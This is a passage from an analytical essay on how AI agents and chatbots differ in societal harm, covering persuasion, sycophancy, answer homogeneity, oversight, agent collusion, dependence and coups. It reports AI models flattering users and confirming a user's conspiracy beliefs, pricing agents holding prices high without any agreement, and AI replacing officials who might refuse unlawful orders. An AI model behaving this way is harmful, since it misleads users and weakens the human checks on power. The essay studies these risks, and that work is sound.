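Most of these effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers also found no detectable effect on a new donation decision. They had paid participants to keep reading for a quarter of an hour, and few voters would read that long for a campaign. One conversation is therefore unlikely to decide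 an election months later. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

Persuasive chatbots could still concentrate power. If only rich campaigns have the best models, those campaigns gain power. If both sides use the same model, its developer gains power, because the developer decides which positions the model will argue for. But cheap persuasive chatbots could also help a small charity compete with a large one, and people may learn from them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which chatbots increased political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet.

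### Flattery and handed-over judgement

The AI systems in those experiments had instructions to change people's minds. An ordinary chatbot is more likely to agree with its user, which researchers call sycophancy. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues attribute this to training, because developers reward models partly for replies that people like, and most conversations have no correct answer to check the reply against. OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o in April 2025 because of its sycophancy, but they say the incentive remains.

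*Who's in Charge?* examined how often such behaviour could distort people's beliefs or choices. Its researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. People also labelled a sample, and more than 95% of the AI ratings were within one level of theirs on a four-level scale.

A severe risk of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. In these cases, Claude endorsed what the user already believed more often than it invented a falsehood, which it seldom did. For instance, it wrote "CONFIRMED" to people who thought a conspiracy was watching them. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

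Other users let Claude make judgements for them. They asked it whether a partner was abusive, or sent that partner messages Claude had written, word for word. Some regretted it afterwards, and one summary of these conversations includes the phrase "it wasn't me". The researchers found that 0.048% of conversations showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and 0.018% showed signs that the user had acted against their own values. At 100 million conversations a day, those rates would mean about 48,000 and 18,000 daily cases. The true rates may be higher, since many people would never return to the chat to say they regretted what they did.

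In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with at least a moderate risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. Training a chatbot on such ratings could make the problem worse. To test this, the researchers gave Claude 360 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies and used a model of the kind developers use in training to select among its answers. This selection did not make risky answers much rarer or much more common.

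This is good evidence that flattery misleads some individuals, but weak evidence that it hardens an electorate's opinions, because the researchers saw each conversation separately and could not follow anyone over time. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think flattery would have this wider effect only if chatbots replaced sources that had exposed people to disagreement, chatbots with long-term memory became common, and companies cared more about keeping users than correcting them. They also accept that earlier fears about "filter bubbles" on social media were overstated.

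### How alike the answers are

Flattery would push users apart, but using the same models could make their ideas more alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 language models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82.

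These figures are less striking than they look, because Jiang and colleagues compared them with answers to unrelated requests, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that any two mottos for the same company will share a topic and vocabulary. They found that even when two answers to the same request gave different ideas, 20% to 32% of pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so some of the sameness remains after accounting for shared topic and vocabulary.

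Schaeffer and colleagues also reexamined the study's best-known example, in which models wrote metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two main groups of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. In 750 new answers from 15 newer models, some of which offered several comparisons, 80.5% used the river. The weaver, at 13.6%, was less common than a sculptor (18.4%) or a pickpocket (16.4%), and there were many rarer comparisons. To measure that variety, Schaeffer and colleagues calculated an effective number of comparisons,

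exp(−Σ p ln p),

where p is each comparison's share. It equals 5 if five comparisons are equally common. Among answers that settled on a single metaphor, it was only 1.86. So the critics reject the description of two groups but find an even stronger concentration on one.

Answers about time were among the least varied across the twelve topics tested. Changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers, which helps a user who wants variety, but someone who has received one pleasant metaphor has no way of knowing that most other people received the same one.

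Neither study compared the models with people answering the same requests, and people also use the river metaphor. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite work by Padmakumar and He that found models' ideas were less varied than people's. The size of the difference probably depends on the task.

### Harmless answers that add up

Suppose a million people ask a chatbot why their rent has gone up. Each receives an accurate answer that begins with the housing shortage and mentions pricing software in the last line, so none of them has reason to complain. But when their city holds a consultation on rents, most of those who speak will describe the problem as a shortage. Officials would then be relying on opinions that seem independent but were shaped by the same chatbot.

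Research on the media makes this plausible. According to Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, newspapers and television have mainly influenced which issues people consider and how people describe them. In their draft, they also cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people who wrote with the help of an opinionated model shifted their own views towards its position.

Rivals can attack a newspaper's slant because it is public, but a chatbot gives its account of rents in a million private conversations, and no critic sees more than a few of them. That makes the narrowing of debate a systemic harm like those Chan and colleagues fear from agents, even though it can happen without agents.

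Nobody has yet shown such narrowing across a whole society. Companies that want models to make scientific discoveries have a reason to make them more inventive. That reason is weaker for models used in government offices and law firms, which often prefer safe wording. Flattery and sameness could also occur together. For example, two neighbours might each become more certain of opposite views on rent control while defending them in the same phrases.

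### When nobody checks each act

A chatbot's user can ignore a bad suggestion, but an agent may send an email or move money before its user checks. Having a person approve each step reduces this risk, but how much depends on how many mistakes the person catches. As a rough illustration, suppose a task takes 40 steps and the AI makes a damaging mistake in 1% of steps. An agent working alone will make at least one such mistake in about 33% of tasks (1 − 0.99^40). If a person approves every step and catches 90% of the mistakes, the figure falls to about 4%. If the person catches only 10%, it is still about 30%.

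The difference between a chatbot and an agent therefore depends on how carefully people check the AI's output. The users in *Who's in Charge?* who copied out Claude's messages and replied "perfect" hardly checked them, so an agent that sent the messages itself would have changed little. An agent would change much more for an experienced recruiter who reads rejected applications and overrules the software.

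Testers can measure the 1% by checking single answers. To learn whether the final figure is 4% or 30%, they have to run whole tasks, and for a chatbot they have to include the people who will use it. A test with attentive experts would make a chatbot seem safer than it is for someone who is tired or distressed.

### Volume without human effort

Chatbots have removed most of the effort of writing, but a person still has to start each conversation and send each letter. A million conversations of 14 minutes would take human canvassers about 233,000 hours, or roughly 130 years of full-time work for one person. Agents could hold all of them in a few days and choose whom to contact next.

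Reach may matter more than skill at persuasion, because the number of people who see a message varies far more than its power to persuade each of them, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out. They write that political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI for two-way text conversations with members of the public, so this difference in reach is no longer purely hypothetical. It is less clear how much of the work those systems direct themselves. Checks on who may open an account could also keep AI from reaching many of the people it targets.

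A mass-mailing platform was enough to produce the 20,000 emails to the Californian air regulator, so campaigns can reach that volume without agents. But agents might let groups that cannot afford a consultant send as many.

Testing messages one by one misses the harm caused by their volume. A safety filter that stops abusive letters would still let through a million polite ones that break no rule, and these can overwhelm an office. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues want evaluations that treat a public office as a system with limited capacity. Testers could send the staff of a mock agency 100 letters, then 10,000, and measure how many of the residents' main points reached the final report.

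### Agents that react to one another

Two people's chatbots may give similar answers because they were trained similarly, but one chatbot's answer normally reaches another only when a person passes it on. Agents can deal with one another directly and very quickly. In experiments, pricing agents kept prices above the competitive level without any agreement, and agents in the naming game settled on a letter that none of them had initially preferred.

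Von Thun also fears that agents could make coordinated purchases or investments that threaten financial stability. This is only an argument so far, but it is plausible if many investors' agents run on the same model. If all of them would sell after a 5% fall in price, the first sales could push the price down far enough to set off the rest. Human investors also panic together, and older trading software already reacts to prices, so it is unclear how much risk language models would add.

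Of the five differences, this one has the most experimental support and is the hardest to detect by testing single conversations. Testers need to put many agents together and vary their number, their models and the records they keep of earlier encounters. Chan and colleagues recommend running such simulations before a system is widely deployed. They caution that a harm found in a simulation is a reason to investigate further, but that finding none does not show the system is safe.

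### Access to accounts

Von Thun is probably right that access to accounts makes an agent harder to leave than a chatbot, but he underrates how attached people can become to a chatbot without such access. Some users in *Who's in Charge?* asked Claude whether to shower or eat first, and worried about reaching the message limit. In about a quarter of the conversations that showed at least moderate dependence, the user had no other working source of support.

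These two kinds of dependence call for different remedies. Reconnecting accounts to a new agent takes time, and a law could require companies to make it easier. A law on data transfer would probably do little for somebody who regards a particular chatbot as their only friend. Both kinds of dependence give a company influence over its users, but access to their accounts also gives it influence over the shops and hotels that want to reach them.

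Researchers can't detect either kind from a single conversation. They would have to follow the same people for months, offer some of them a good alternative and see who switched. Following people over time could also show whether a chatbot was changing what they want. Chan and colleagues note that training a recommendation system to keep people engaged for a long time can reward it for changing their preferences. The same could be true of a chatbot with a long memory, even if a reviewer found nothing wrong with any one reply.

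### Workers who could have refused

A chatbot can draft an unlawful order, but an official has to sign it and other people have to carry it out. If agents do that work, those people lose the chance to refuse. This difference matters most to the arguments about coups and the gradual loss of human influence, but it has the least evidence, because no government has yet replaced its officials or soldiers with AI.

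Chatbots could also reduce the number of people able to refuse, but by less. If chatbots let twenty-five officials do the work of the fifty in the coup example, the chance that nobody refuses an unlawful order would rise from 0.5% to about 7% (0.9^25), compared with 35% when agents leave only ten officials. Agents could also replace all the officials, which chatbots could not do because someone has to read their answers.

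Testers can ask a model to help with an unlawful order and record whether it refuses. But a model that refuses to help arrest an opposition leader may agree to find an address in one conversation, plan a route in a second and book a van in a third. Testers therefore need to give it the whole job in separate pieces, as a plotter might. Because these tests only measure the model's behavior, judging the danger also requires counting the people who would know about the order and still have the authority to stop it.

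### The seven cases compared

The table applies these differences to the seven cases. "Argued" means the addition is based on prediction or reasoning, without direct evidence from experiments or agents in use.

| Case | Would the harm arise with chatbots alone? | What agency adds | Evidence for the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments to a Californian regulator | Yes. People can send chatbot-written emails through a mailing platform. | Agents could follow the agenda, rewrite messages and pose as senders when officials reply. | Argued |
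| Delegates in public discussions | Partly. People who ask a chatbot what to say may repeat its leanings. | The people represented are absent, and the agents influence one another. | Experiments only |
| Hiring | Yes. Recruiters who rely on similar chatbots can reject the same applicants. | No recruiter remains to rescue someone the model wrongly rejected. | Argued |
| Rents and other prices | Partly. Landlords could follow similar advice from one chatbot. | Agents can react within minutes and keep prices high without an agreement. | Experiments only for language models; some field evidence for older software |
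| Personal agents | Partly. A chatbot can recommend its owner's products. | The owner gains access to accounts and may control which sellers reach the user. | Observed: agents with such access, and shops that block them. Experiments only: a strong preference for the first offer. Argued: lock-in and high commissions |
| Seizing power | Hardly. Chatbots could help with plans and propaganda. | Agents and robots replace officials and soldiers who might refuse. | Argued |
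| Gradual loss of influence | Partly. Chatbots can shape culture and reduce the number of staff. | Institutions stop needing people for nearly all kinds of work. | Argued |

The evidence is strongest for interactions between agents, because researchers can observe them in simulated markets and debates. It is weakest for the most serious harms, which nobody could reproduce in a laboratory. The systems used in hiring and in the Californian campaign were not known to be agents, and much of the harm people complain of in those cases would remain without agents.

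### Where agents may do less harm

One advantage of agents over chatbots is that their actions usually leave a trace. If an agent buys the wrong train ticket, the railway and the bank both have a record of the purchase, and the traveller will notice by the day of the trip. Someone who picks up a false belief from a chatbot may never find out. Companies also keep transcripts of conversations, which *Who's in Charge?* relied on, but these seldom show what the user came to believe. Hackenburg and colleagues could measure persuasion only because they had asked people for their opinions before and after.

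Other people can also intervene when an agent acts. A bank can block a payment, a shop can cancel an order, and a court can order an employer to reconsider an applicant. Nobody can intervene in a similar way when a chatbot influences its user's opinions, and few people would want a government to do so.

For these reasons, it may be safer to let an agent book a hundred hotel rooms than to let a chatbot advise a hundred thousand voters, even though the agent has more freedom to act. But records help only if companies keep them and investigators can obtain and understand them. They are more useful for investigating a single act with a clear victim, such as a stolen payment, than a harm spread across a market. With a complete log of every rent an agent set, investigators could see what tenants paid, but they would still have to work out what the rents would have been without the agent.
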